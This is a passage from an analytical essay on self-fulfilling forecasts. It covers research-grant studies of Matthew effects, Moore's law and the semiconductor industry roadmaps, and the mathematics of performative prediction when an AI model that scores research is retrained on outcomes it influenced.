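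The programme's second grant was larger but had far less effect. Its only measurable result was a small rise in patents weighted by citations, according to Howell's own summary in the US National Bureau of Economic Research's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Almost 40 per cent of the first-round winners never applied for the second grant, and Howell found signs that the firms with better prospects tended not to apply (adverse selection).

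The contrast with the NIH probably has more to do with rejected applicants' alternatives than with the difference between patents and papers. A university laboratory that misses one grant can often carry on with another, while a young company that can't pay for a prototype may have no other way to find out whether its technology works. The size of a grant is a poor guide to its effect, since $150,000 changed more for the companies than the larger grant that followed.

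### Narrow losers who later did better

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) found the opposite of a Matthew effect on research quality among junior scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly lost an NIH grant. The narrow losers were more likely to disappear from the NIH system. But those who stayed published highly cited papers at a higher rate than the narrow winners, despite averaging $0.29 million less NIH funding per person over the first five years. The funding gap closed over the next five.

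Wang, Jones and Wang suggest that the setback improved the work of those who persevered. If so, passing the cutoff lowered the later payoff, and β was negative. But the losers' average could also have risen because the weaker ones left, even if nobody's work improved. Suppose there are 100 winners and 100 losers, and that in each group half write papers that average 20 citations and half write papers that average 10. If all the winners stay, their average is 15. If all 50 of the stronger losers stay but only 10 of the weaker ones do, the remaining losers average 18.3.

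To account for this, Wang, Jones and Wang removed the winners with the weakest later records until both groups had lost the same share of people. In the invented case, that means removing 40 of the weaker winners, which raises the winners' average to 18.3, the same as the losers'. In the NIH data, the losers stayed ahead even after the removal, so Wang, Jones and Wang argued that departures couldn't explain the whole result.

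This reply assumes that everyone who would carry on after losing would also have carried on after winning. Traag and colleagues use a simulation to show what happens when that assumption fails. Suppose 20 of 100 winners apply again, regardless of their citation record, while only the 10 most cited of 100 losers do. Removing the 10 least cited of the returning winners leaves the upper half of a fairly ordinary group. The returning losers are still the top tenth of theirs, so they have the stronger citation record even though rejection has improved nobody.

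Traag and colleagues' own data fit this explanation. Among people who applied again after five years, papers by narrow losers had 6.35 times the average citations for their field and year, against 3.90 times for narrow winners. When they included the researchers who never applied again, there was no clear difference in citations after the first competition. Over ten years, the advantage didn't appear at any funder. A referee whose review accompanies *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* interprets the detailed results as showing that one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund, accounts for the whole effect.

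Another referee suggests instead that many early-career awards require a new line of research, and that winners' citations may dip while they establish it. The replication's six funders don't include the NIH, so it can't show what happened there, but selection now looks like the better explanation of the general pattern. An AI judge would face the same selection problem if its training record included only projects that someone had kept going. The neglected directions in that record would all have survived neglect, so neglect would look harmless.

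### Money and reputation

A high score can raise a project's payoff by bringing in resources that make better work possible. It can also change how people receive work that would have been the same without it. In the laboratory example, extra engineers help compression research produce more findings, which is a real gain. If the judge's endorsement only leads more people to read and cite papers on compression, the recorded payoff rises but the research is no better. β includes both effects, and a judge trained on citations can't distinguish them.

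Merton's account of the Matthew effect was largely about how other scientists receive published work. As *Gender gaps in research productivity and recognition among elite scientists* summarises it, researchers tend to choose what to read by the author's reputation, so two publications of equal merit receive unequal recognition. This is hard to test because well-known scientists may also write better papers.

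In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), Azoulay, Stuart and Wang studied papers that scientists had published before they received a prestigious appointment at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research. The appointment brings money as well as prestige, but money can't improve a paper that is already in print. They compared citations to these papers with citations to similar papers by scientists who weren't appointed. The appointment raised citations slightly and for a short time. The effect was larger when the quality of the paper was uncertain and when the scientist had been less prominent.

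Experiments on visible popularity outside science show larger swings. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, set up a website where visitors could listen to and download unknown songs. Some visitors saw only the songs. Others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one, and the researchers divided these visitors into separate "worlds", each with its own download counts. Visible counts made the most popular songs more popular, and different worlds produced different hits. Quality still mattered somewhat. Songs that did best among visitors who saw no counts rarely did badly in the worlds with counts, and the worst rarely did well, but most songs could rank almost anywhere.

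In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014), van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues used working websites to give money to crowdfunding projects, awards to Wikipedia editors, favourable ratings to product reviewers and signatures to online petitions, choosing the recipients at random. In all four settings, recipients of this early success went on to have more success than those not chosen, but larger gifts added little beyond the effect of small ones. If research works the same way, β is highest for the first bit of recognition and falls after that, so a linear formula would exaggerate how large a favourite's lead can become.

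The effect on finished papers may have been much smaller because signing a petition takes seconds, while a scientist who builds on a paper usually has to read it and may find that it doesn't work. The exception for papers of uncertain quality is worrying because people are most likely to consult a judge about research they can't easily assess themselves. A judge's score could also influence readers without any prize attached, much as a paper's position in a list can affect how many people notice it.

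For the small companies, money seems to have mattered more than reputation. Howell concluded that the grant's effect probably didn't come from investors treating it as a certificate of quality. The money was useful because it paid for prototypes. A European programme provides a more direct test because it gave some firms a quality stamp without funding. The stamp alone didn't improve their performance.

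The two Matthew-effect studies leave unresolved whether reputation helps applicants win grants. Bol and colleagues think previous winners in the Dutch system benefited because reviewers could see their earlier awards. Traag and colleagues found no such favour among reviewers elsewhere. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a 2025 overview, accepts that some repeated success reflects real differences in quality but warns that feedback from earlier success can amplify those differences too much.

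### Predicted success and the effect of funding

A judge that predicts success perfectly can still recommend the wrong project to fund. Suppose a funder can support only one of two research directions, A and B, and knows how likely each is to succeed with and without its money.

| Direction | Chance of success if funded | Chance of success if unfunded | Gain from funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
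| B | 30% | 5% | 25 points |

If a funder can support only one of two projects, the one more likely to succeed may not be the better choice. For example, project A might have a 60% chance of success with funding and 50% without, while project B has a 30% chance with funding and 5% without. A judge trained to predict success picks A, which is more likely to succeed whether or not it is funded, but funding makes more difference to B. Over 100 such choices, always funding A gives an expected 65 successes (60 from A and 5 from B), while always funding B gives 80 (50 from A and 30 from B). A funder that follows the judge can therefore expect 15 fewer successes, even if all the judge's forecasts are accurate.

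The funder's accounts would hide the loss if they reported only what its grantees achieved, because choosing A gives it 60 successes to announce and choosing B gives it 30. Its record would also exaggerate A's advantage over B. With A always funded and B never funded, A succeeds 60 per cent of the time and B 5 per cent, a gap of 55 points. With equal funding, the gap would be 30 points. A judge retrained on this record would have more reason to choose A.

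The judge has to estimate the difference between a project's outcome with funding and its outcome without it, but the record contains only one of these for each project. Training the judge only on funded projects wouldn't be enough, since A also beats B when both have money. Howell found that grants did more for firms with less access to finance, which suggests that some real projects are like B, with modest prospects that depend heavily on the money.

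The gain from funding also depends on what other funders do. A may have a 50 per cent chance without this funder's money because another funder would step in. If the other funder closed, A's chance without support might fall to 20 per cent, and the gain from funding it would rise to 40 points, more than the gain for B. One funder's estimates of these gains could therefore go out of date when another funder changed its rules.

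Regression discontinuity helps only if some projects like A and B are close to the funding cutoff. If the cutoff is 45 and the judge scores A at 60 and B at 30, neither is close. The funder always supports A and never supports B, so its records don't show how A would do without the money or B with it. To find out, the funder would sometimes have to act against the judge's advice, for instance by choosing some winners at random.

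## Moore's law and the semiconductor roadmaps as forecasts that shaped their outcome

Grant records show how one funder's decision affects one applicant, but not what happens when a whole industry plans around the same forecast. The best-known case is Moore's law, the expectation that the number of components on a computer chip will double every year or two. Chipmakers and their suppliers built shared timetables, called roadmaps, around it, and many writers have called the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. There is good evidence that the roadmaps changed what companies did, but it is much harder to tell whether they made chips improve faster.

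### A forecast about cost

Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects start to ruin too many chips. Suppose a chip costs $1 to make, however many components it has. If it has 50 components and 90 per cent of chips work, each working component costs 2.2 cents. With 100 components and only 40 per cent of chips working, each costs 2.5 cents, so the 50-component chip is cheaper per component. If engineers then get 80 per cent of the 100-component chips to work, the cost falls to 1.25 cents, making the larger chip cheaper per component.

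In 1965, chips with about 50 components had the lowest cost per component, and that number had been doubling roughly every year. Moore's trend line ran through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He extended it ten years, to 65,000 components in 1975. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reported in 2005 that the industry managed nine doublings in that time instead of ten.

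In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) lowered the forecast to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. By 1975 he was at Intel, which he had co-founded. He calculated that complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. Moore thought this source was nearly exhausted, because a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, already packed its parts about as tightly as was practical. Larger chips and finer lines alone had produced a little over nine doublings in 16 years, or one about every 21 months.

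In *Establishing Moore's Law*, Mollick (2006) found that Moore was right about the new rate but wrong about when it would start. The slowdown came almost immediately because natural background radiation disturbed the new memory chips and made them fail. Moore told Mollick in 2005 that he didn't think anyone had planned their business around the 1975 forecast. If he was right, β was close to zero in the early years, and the forecasts did well because Moore understood the technology.

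*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) gives a less modest account, in which Moore designed the law to drive innovation, sell chips and outcompete other firms. Intel could keep to the law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted it heavily. The two accounts are compatible if the promotion took years to have much effect on other companies' plans.

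### From forecast to timetable

American chipmakers began writing roadmaps together in 1987, after Japanese companies had taken three-quarters of the world market for DRAM, the standard computer memory chip. Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* describes the process from inside SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chipmakers and the federal government. About 20 planners from its future member companies identified topics for some 30 workshops, on subjects from lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon) to robotics. SEMATECH based its first five-year plan on the results.

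In 1991, the MicroTech 2000 workshop considered whether the industry could have a manufacturing process with 0.12-micrometre features by 2000, well ahead of existing forecasts. People in the industry generally thought the technology could be accelerated, but they questioned whether it would be worth the money. The Semiconductor Industry Association then asked Moore to lead a broader effort. In November 1992, about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas for three days and drew up a schedule for the next 15 years. They also divided up the target cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon, allotting 35 per cent to lithography. Almost 300 people took part in an update in 1994.

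| Smallest feature (micrometres) | MicroTech 2000 target | 1992 roadmap | 1994 roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1993 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1996 | 1998 | 1998 |
| 0.18 | 1998 | 2001 | 2001 |
| 0.12 or 0.13 | 2000 | 2004 | 2004 |

The organisers of the 1994 roadmap assumed that complexity would keep rising fourfold every three years, or doubling every 18 months. Spencer and Seidel report that many experts challenged this, but nobody could get agreement on how much progress would slow, so the organisers kept Moore's law. A forecast can become a plan in this way even if many of the planners doubt it, because each alternative has fewer supporters.

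SEMATECH adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan, and the US government used it to help set priorities for semiconductor research. At the end of the 1990s it became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS. ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) expressed the hope that the whole industry would share the burden of research investment more evenly. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States jointly sponsored ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2009).

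The sponsors released the last edition in 2016, and the engineering society IEEE started a successor with a broader scope. By then only a handful of companies could afford to make the most advanced chips. A few large companies can agree on dates with their suppliers privately, which may have made a public timetable less necessary. Phones and data centres also had different requirements for chips, so a single measure of progress suited the industry less well.

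### Why a shared date can make itself come true

To start making a new generation of chips in 2001, a chipmaker needed machines that could print finer lines, light-sensitive coatings that worked with those machines, and instruments to inspect the results. Each supplier had to start work years earlier, before anyone knew whether the others would succeed. The printing machine was of little use until the coating was ready and a chipmaker had built a factory for both. A supplier that finished two years early would have money tied up in a product nobody could use, and one that finished late would hold up everyone else. A shared timetable let each company work backwards from the same date.

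The size of silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, shows how much agreement can matter by itself. The 1992 roadmap gave the diameter only as between 200 and 400 millimetres for the generations from 1998 onwards. The 1994 roadmap settled on 300 millimetres for the 0.18 and 0.13 micron generations. A company designing factory equipment needs to know which size its customers will use, even though no law of physics required exactly 300 millimetres.

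An invented example with one chipmaker and one toolmaker shows why both fast and slow progress can be stable. Each company decides whether to keep pace with the roadmap or slow down. The first number in each cell is the chipmaker's profit and the second is the toolmaker's.

| | Toolmaker keeps pace | Toolmaker slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker keeps pace | 8, 8 | −2, 4 |
| Chipmaker slows down | 4, −2 | 4, 4 |

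If the chipmaker expects the toolmaker to keep pace, it earns 8 by keeping pace too and 4 by slowing down. If it expects the toolmaker to slow down, it loses 2 by keeping pace and still earns 4 by slowing down. The toolmaker faces the same payoffs. Neither company therefore gains by changing course alone when both keep pace or when both slow down, even though both earn more when both keep pace.

The chipmaker's decision depends on p, the probability it assigns to the toolmaker being ready. Keeping pace has an expected profit of 8p − 2(1 − p), which exceeds 4 when p is above 60 per cent. A published roadmap can raise p without changing anyone's technology or costs. If it raises p from 50 to 70 per cent for both companies, both will invest, and publishing the roadmap will have helped the industry meet the roadmap's date.

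Small changes in confidence matter more when many suppliers are involved. Suppose the chipmaker needs five suppliers and will invest only if the chance that all five will be ready is at least 60 per cent. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready, the chance that all five are ready is 59 per cent, and the chipmaker does not invest. If each has a 95 per cent chance, the chance that all five are ready is 77 per cent, and the chipmaker invests.

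The same table shows the limits of a forecast. If the next generation becomes harder to make and keeping pace costs each company an extra 5, each company's profit when both keep pace falls from 8 to 3. Each would then rather slow down, whatever it expects the other to do. A roadmap can help companies coordinate on keeping pace when that benefits all of them, but it can't hold them to it when each would earn more by slowing down.

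Competing chipmakers are in a different position because one can gain when another is late. Mollick describes an example from the late 1970s and early 1980s, before any roadmap existed. American companies tried to build new technology into their 64K memory chips and ran into delays. Previously, a delay at the few firms able to make a new chip could have postponed the whole generation, but this time Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years before the Americans. Being first let them raise production quickly and cut their costs, so prices had already fallen when their rivals arrived. Such competition can keep an industry moving at a regular pace without anyone believing a forecast.

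### A forecast that people use and a forecast that comes true because of it

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of technology and finance, distinguished several ways a model can affect the world it describes. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, summarise three of them. Performativity is generic when people use a model, effective when using it changes what they do, and Barnesian (after the sociologist Barry Barnes) when using it makes the world more like the model. The standard example of the Barnesian kind is the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing stock options, which became more accurate because it influenced traders' behaviour. MacKenzie used the term counterperformativity for the opposite case, in which using a model makes it less accurate.

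An investor who puts Moore's law on a slide is an example of generic performativity, but the roadmaps provide direct evidence of effective performativity. The 1992 participants concluded that the industry was investing too little in chip design, testing and packaging compared with manufacturing. Spencer and Seidel report that this influenced SEMATECH's board to order new work on these areas in 1993. SEMATECH also organised its programmes around the technologies listed in the roadmap. However, Spencer and Seidel both worked at SEMATECH and had reasons to think well of the process.

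To show Barnesian performativity, one would have to establish that chips followed the predicted curve more closely than they would have without the prediction. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) suggests that patterns of technical progress persist partly because engineers and investors expect them to, and so put their effort into continuing them. Van Lente and Rip's *Expectations in Technological Developments* (1998) describes how an expectation can become an obligation. Once a laboratory's competitors and customers expect a fourfold gain in three years, a twofold gain counts as falling behind, even if it would have been impressive in isolation. The Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50* describes Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy that guided executives worldwide.

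These accounts explain how a forecast could make itself true, but they don't measure how much this one did. Schaller (2001) makes a more limited claim in *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry*, his study of the roadmap's origins and evolution. He treats the roadmap as one important part of a broader industrial arrangement with technological, economic and institutional roots.

The dates in the roadmaps don't fit a simple account of self-fulfilment. The 1994 edition expected 0.13-micrometre chips in 2004, but Intel was already selling processors made with a 0.13-micrometre process in 2001. Differences in how companies and roadmaps measure features probably don't explain a gap this large. The industry therefore came closer to the MicroTech 2000 target, which it had thought might not be worth the money, than to the date it had adopted. This may be because companies treated the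 published date as one to beat. If so, the roadmap sped up progress and became less accurate as a result, which is effective but not Barnesian performativity.

The law's changing definition also makes its accuracy hard to interpret. Mollick argues that Moore's law looks like a single successful prediction because people replaced each version as the industry changed. Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, helped to popularise the law in a 1977 article with a graph that Moore had drawn two years earlier. The graph had a gap between 1965 and 1968 because Moore had left out chips that fell well short of what was possible. Noyce didn't explain this, so readers saw almost 20 years of steady growth. Mollick's own data on 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s show a doubling about every 26 months, but the industry called this rate "Moore's law" only after seeing it. Tuomi, in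 *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, objects that people have stretched the law well beyond Moore's original assumptions, from manufacturing costs to processor performance and social development.

### Technologies that improved without a roadmap

Many other technologies have also improved exponentially, most without anything like the ITRS. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) compared formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies, many of them ordinary industrial chemicals. A formula in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year did nearly as well as the best one, in which costs fall as companies accumulate production experience. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) modelled the progress of 53 technologies as exponential trends with random shocks, and found that the trends were useful for forecasting.

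This greatly weakens any argument from the shape of the curve. If chemical manufacturers can achieve steady exponential progress without a famous law, steady progress in chips doesn't show that anyone was following a forecast. The comparison is less informative about the rate of progress, because chips improved far faster than most technologies in these collections, and a roadmap could have contributed to the difference. The physics of chips is a strong rival explanation, since a smaller transistor is usually cheaper as well, whereas a molecule of ammonia can't be made smaller. The collections also favour technologies that stayed important enough for someone to keep records for decades.

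Physics also limited what the roadmaps could achieve. The 1992 participants expected chips to run at ever higher frequencies and at lower voltages. For years, engineers could lower the voltage as they shrank the transistors, which kept the heat manageable. In the mid-2000s they could no longer lower it enough, because too much current leaked through transistors that were switched off. Processor frequencies levelled off at a few gigahertz, while the number of transistors went on rising. The same companies had used the same roadmaps for both frequency and transistor count, so publishing a target was not enough to make the industry reach it.

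Keeping to the curve also took many more researchers over time. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This shows that the technology did not advance at a fixed rate by itself, and that belief in Moore's law could not replace research.

But the estimate could equally support the argument for self-fulfilment. Companies may have hired more researchers each year to achieve the progress that was forecast, in which case the forecast helped bring about that progress by increasing hiring. Alternatively, they may have hired more because the market was growing and they could pay for more research. An 18-fold rise over about 43 years is about 7 per cent a year, and Spencer and Seidel report that the industry had grown by more than 15 per cent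 a year for several decades up to 1995. Even allowing for inflation, growing sales alone could probably have paid for the extra researchers. The totals can't show whether companies would have spent the money this way without Moore's law.

A convincing test of the roadmap's effect would need a second chip industry with the same physics, customers and competitors but no roadmap. The nearest substitute is comparing the years before and after the roadmap began in 1992. Memory chips were already improving at a regular pace in the 1980s, which suggests that competition and technology could produce most of the regularity. Progress then sped up in the late 1990s, as we would expect if companies were trying to beat the roadmap. But demand for personal computers and internet equipment was growing rapidly in the same years, so the comparison can't separate the roadmap's effect from the effect of a larger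 market.

The most persuasive evidence that the roadmaps shaped the outcome concerns decisions that companies had to make together, such as the wafer size. The companies would probably have agreed on a size eventually without the roadmaps, but the roadmaps may have saved them a few years of uncertainty, and perhaps the cost of building equipment for a size the industry didn't adopt.

### Publishing forecasts about research

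Publishing a research forecast is more likely to help it come true when the people who act on it need one another's work. Suppose a judge predicts that automated proof checking will be useful within three years. If one group builds the software, another translates existing mathematics into a form it can read, and a third trains people to use it, each group's work makes the others' more valuable. If all three build competing versions, they may crowd one another out, as the forty groups did in the earlier example. β is positive in the first case and may be negative in the second.

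The chip roadmaps encouraged the first kind of response because they set out what each generation would require from every part of the industry. A judge that gives each direction a single score doesn't provide this information. If it gave proof checking an 8, a laboratory wouldn't know whether to build the software or translate the mathematics, and most laboratories might choose the same task. A forecast that also identified the missing pieces could lead some laboratories to take up neglected work, as the 1992 roadmap did for chip design and packaging.

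The 1992 roadmap covered mainstream silicon technology and excluded other materials from the start. This was reasonable for companies that had to agree on equipment, but we can infer little from silicon's later success about what the same effort would have achieved with other materials.

Basic research may be poorly suited to roadmaps. Spencer and Seidel recommend roadmaps for other areas of science, but they acknowledge that many scientists consider basic research too unpredictable for them. They also write that a roadmap is out of date as soon as it is written. Chipmakers could manage this because they had an agreed measure of progress and revised their dates every few years. Researchers looking for an explanation of a disease may not know which tools they will need, so they have much less to gain from agreeing on a date.

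## What happens when the judge is retrained on results it influenced

Chipmakers revised their roadmaps every few years, using results that earlier roadmaps had helped to produce. Similarly, a laboratory that retrains its judge every year uses results that the judge's earlier scores helped to produce. After enough rounds the scores may stop changing, and they could then reflect the merit of the research, feedback from earlier scores, or a mixture of the two. The mathematics of performative prediction gives fairly complete answers for simple models of this loop, but it is less certain how closely research resembles those models.

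### Two standards for a judge

Let θ stand for a model's settings, such as the weight it gives to each feature of a proposal. *Performative Prediction* defines a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when the model with settings θ is in use. For a judge of research, D(θ) describes the proposals researchers would write, and the payoffs they would get, if funders followed that judge's scores.

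A loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model predicts a single case z, for example by squaring the difference between score and payoff. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

θ appears twice because a change of model changes both the predictions and the outcomes. A good model can therefore mean two things:

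θ_optimal = the θ with the lowest average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ)

θ_stable = the θ with the lowest average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ_stable)

A judge is stable if no other model would predict better on the data generated while that judge was in use. A laboratory can check this with its existing records by retraining the judge and seeing whether it changes. To check whether the judge is optimal, the laboratory would need to know what would have happened under every other judge. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model generates never provide a reason to change it.

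The biased coin from the 2020 paper illustrates the difference, and it could just as well be a research direction that succeeds or fails. Each direction has a feature x, which is +1 if it looks promising and −1 if it doesn't. The model predicts a success rate of 0.5 + θx, and the true rate is

chance of success = 0.5 + μx + εθx

Here μ is the effect of the feature and ε is the effect of the prediction. Raising the predicted chance by one percentage point raises the true chance by ε points, so in this example ε is the feedback strength β. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. With no judge, a promising direction would succeed 70 per cent of the time.

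A judge that learns from data collected before anyone used it finds θ = μ = 0.20. A stable judge has to predict the rate that its own prediction produces, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ / (1 − ε) = 0.25. For the optimal judge, the average squared error works out as

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

and this is lowest at θ = μ / (1 − 2ε) = 0.33.

| Judge | θ | Predicted success of a promising direction | Actual success | Average squared error |
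|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before deployment | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal judge has the lowest error even though it exaggerates by more than six percentage points. An event that happens 77 per cent of the time is easier to predict than one that happens 75 per cent of the time, and this gain outweighs the penalty for exaggerating. The judge predicts 17 per cent for unpromising directions, which then succeed 23 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent if there were no judge. A laboratory that chose its judge by error after deployment would therefore have a reason to prefer one that pushes outcomes towards extremes. A judge can be "stable" or "optimal" without leading to more good research.

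### When retraining settles

In the coin example, retraining takes θ from 0.20 to 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496, and so on towards 0.25. The main theorem of *Performative Prediction* uses three numbers to state conditions under which retraining always converges like this.

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models' settings differ by a distance d, the data they bring about differ by at most εd. (The distance between two distributions is the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one into the other.)
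- Curvature, γ, is the least steepness with which the loss curves upwards around its minimum.
- Smoothness, L, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a case changes by one unit. The paper calls this β, which already has another meaning here.

Retraining converges to a single stable point, from any starting point, if

ε < γ / L

To see why, it helps to picture the average loss as a bowl, with the retrained model at the bottom. If two models' settings differ by d, the data they bring about differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their bowls differ by at most Lεd. Because each bowl has curvature of at least γ, the two bottoms are at most Lεd / γ apart. One round of retraining therefore leaves the models at most Lε / γ times as far apart as before. If that factor is below 1, every round brings them closer together.

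Retraining a stable model produces the same model, so retraining any other model must shrink its distance from the stable one by the same factor in each round. In the coin example, L and γ are both 2 and the factor is 0.2, so the distance falls from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

The paper also limits how far the stable point can be from the optimal one:

distance between θ_stable and θ_optimal ≤ 2Kε / γ

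K is the most the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. For the coin, K is 2 and the bound is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.08. The bound is loose, but it shrinks to zero as the feedback does. So when feedback is weak, a laboratory that retrains until its judge stops changing will end up close to the lowest possible error.

The theorem does not apply when there is a cutoff, because a tiny change in score can then cause a large change in outcome. The earlier direction yields 4 findings with staff and 8 without. If the laboratory staffs anything scoring at least 6, a score of 8 brings in staff and the direction yields 4 findings. The retrained judge then scores it 4, the laboratory withdraws the staff, and the direction yields 8 again. *Performative Prediction* gives a similar example in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining makes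 the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and the optimal forecast is one half, which is always wrong by one half.

Too little curvature is just as harmful. If the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, each retraining moves the model to one end of the permitted range. The paper shows that even very weak feedback can then make the model alternate between the two ends.

The theorem's condition is stricter than necessary, at least in the paper's simulation of a bank that scores loan applicants. The simulation used data on 18,357 people, who could adjust three of their ten recorded features to look more creditworthy. Retraining settled within a few rounds for small values of ε and failed to settle for large ones, although only the smallest value, 0.01, met the condition.

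### Strong feedback and a penalty on large scores

For some kinds of payoff, feedback may be too strong for this theorem to apply. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) asks what retraining does when a model's own influence accounts for most of the outcome. His basic model has the same form as the research payoff formula, s + β × score, and he calls s the stable signal.

Suppose the laboratory retrains its judge to keep the following quantity as small as possible on average for each direction:

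(new score − payoff)² + δ × (new score)²

The second term is a penalty on large scores, and δ sets its strength. Machine-learning engineers call such a penalty regularisation and normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise. Setting the derivative with respect to the new score to zero gives 2(new score − expected payoff) + 2δ × new score = 0, so the new score is the expected payoff divided by 1 + δ. The payoff came about under the old score, which gives the rule for one round of retraining:

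score(t+1) = (s + β × score(t)) / (1 + δ)

The table applies this rule to a direction with s = 1 and a starting score of 0.2.

| Round | β = 0.5, δ = 0 | β = 1.2, δ = 0 | β = 1.2, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 2.49 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 3.99 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 5.78 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.94 | 1.17 |
| Limit | 2.00 | none | 1.25 |

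With β = 0.5, the gap between the score and its limit of 2 shrinks by half each round. With β = 1.2, each extra point of score adds more than one point of payoff, so the score keeps growing. A penalty of δ = 1 halves each new score, which stops the growth. If β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, the score converges to s / (1 + δ − β). When β is negative in this range, the score alternates between values above and below the limit as it converges.

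The penalty works by adding curvature, which raises γ from 2 to 2(1 + δ) while L stays at 2, so the condition of the 2020 theorem becomes β < 1 + δ. Hardt also derives the final scores exactly. If β is the same for every direction, all the final scores are the same multiple of s, and the judge ranks directions by merit, however strong the feedback. He also shows that the rule holds for yes-or-no outcomes if merit and feedback add on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of success).

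The scores can no longer be read directly as forecasts. With β = 1.2 and δ = 1, the judge's score settles at 1.25, but the payoff is 1 + 1.2 × 1.25 = 2.5. A director who reads the score as a number of findings would expect half the actual number.

Convergence can also be very slow. In one of Hardt's illustrations, clicks on a website depend 90 per cent on where the model displays an item and 10 per cent on the item's quality, and retraining still eventually settles on quality. If that means β = 0.9 with no penalty, each round removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so halving the distance takes about seven rounds. A website can retrain seven times in a week, but a funder that waits three years for each round of results would need about 20 years.

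Scores can't grow without limit, because a laboratory has a limited number of engineers, and the experiments that gave people early success at random suggest that β falls as the score rises. A score with strong feedback would then probably climb to a high level and stay there, and the laboratory might mistake the stable score for a lasting discovery about the direction's merit.

### Recovering β from two rounds

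Two rounds of retraining are enough to separate merit from feedback if the model is exactly right. Subtracting the rule for one round from the rule for the next removes s and leaves

β = (1 + δ) × (latest change in score) / (previous change in score)

In the table's first column, the score rises by 0.90 and then by 0.45, so β is 0.45 / 0.90, or 0.5. Merit is then 1.10 − 0.5 × 0.20, or 1. The method works even when the scores diverge. With β = 1.2 and no penalty, the changes are 1.04 and 1.248, and their ratio is 1.2. Hardt points out that a developer could therefore stop after two rounds and calculate the stable point directly.

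This fails if the field changes for some other reason between the rounds. Suppose β is 0.5 and a new public dataset raises s from 1.0 to 1.3 after the first round. The scores are then 0.20, 1.10 and 1.85, so the changes are 0.90 and 0.75. From these, the formula gives β = 0.83, merit of 0.93 and a stable score of 5.6, although the true stable score is now 2.6. If s instead fell by 0.45, the score would be 1.10 in both rounds and the formula would give β = 0, as if there were no feedback.

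Hardt acknowledges that a change in s or β enters the same difference as the feedback. This is a problem because research fields change all the time, as the standards of management journals seem to have done. Small samples also make the estimate harder as the judge approaches its stable point. By the fifth round in the first column, the score rises by only 0.06, so an error of 0.05 in measuring the average payoff could ruin the estimate.

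Drift harms convergence less than it harms measurement. If feedback stays weak enough relative to the penalty, two judges' differing scores for the same direction get closer every round, even if the field keeps changing. With β = 0.5, a starting difference of 4.8 points shrinks to 0.15 after five rounds. An arbitrary bias in the first judge would therefore fade, provided it affected only the starting scores and not β.

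### Ranking by feedback instead of merit

Hardt's encouraging result about rankings requires β to be the same for every direction, which is unlikely in research. Extra compute may help a lot with a method that improves with scale and very little with a mathematical proof. His model allows β to differ between directions. Each direction's stable score is then s / (1 − β), using its own β, so the stable ranking may not follow merit.

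| Direction | s | β | Stable score, δ = 0 | Settled score, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.75 | 0.50 |

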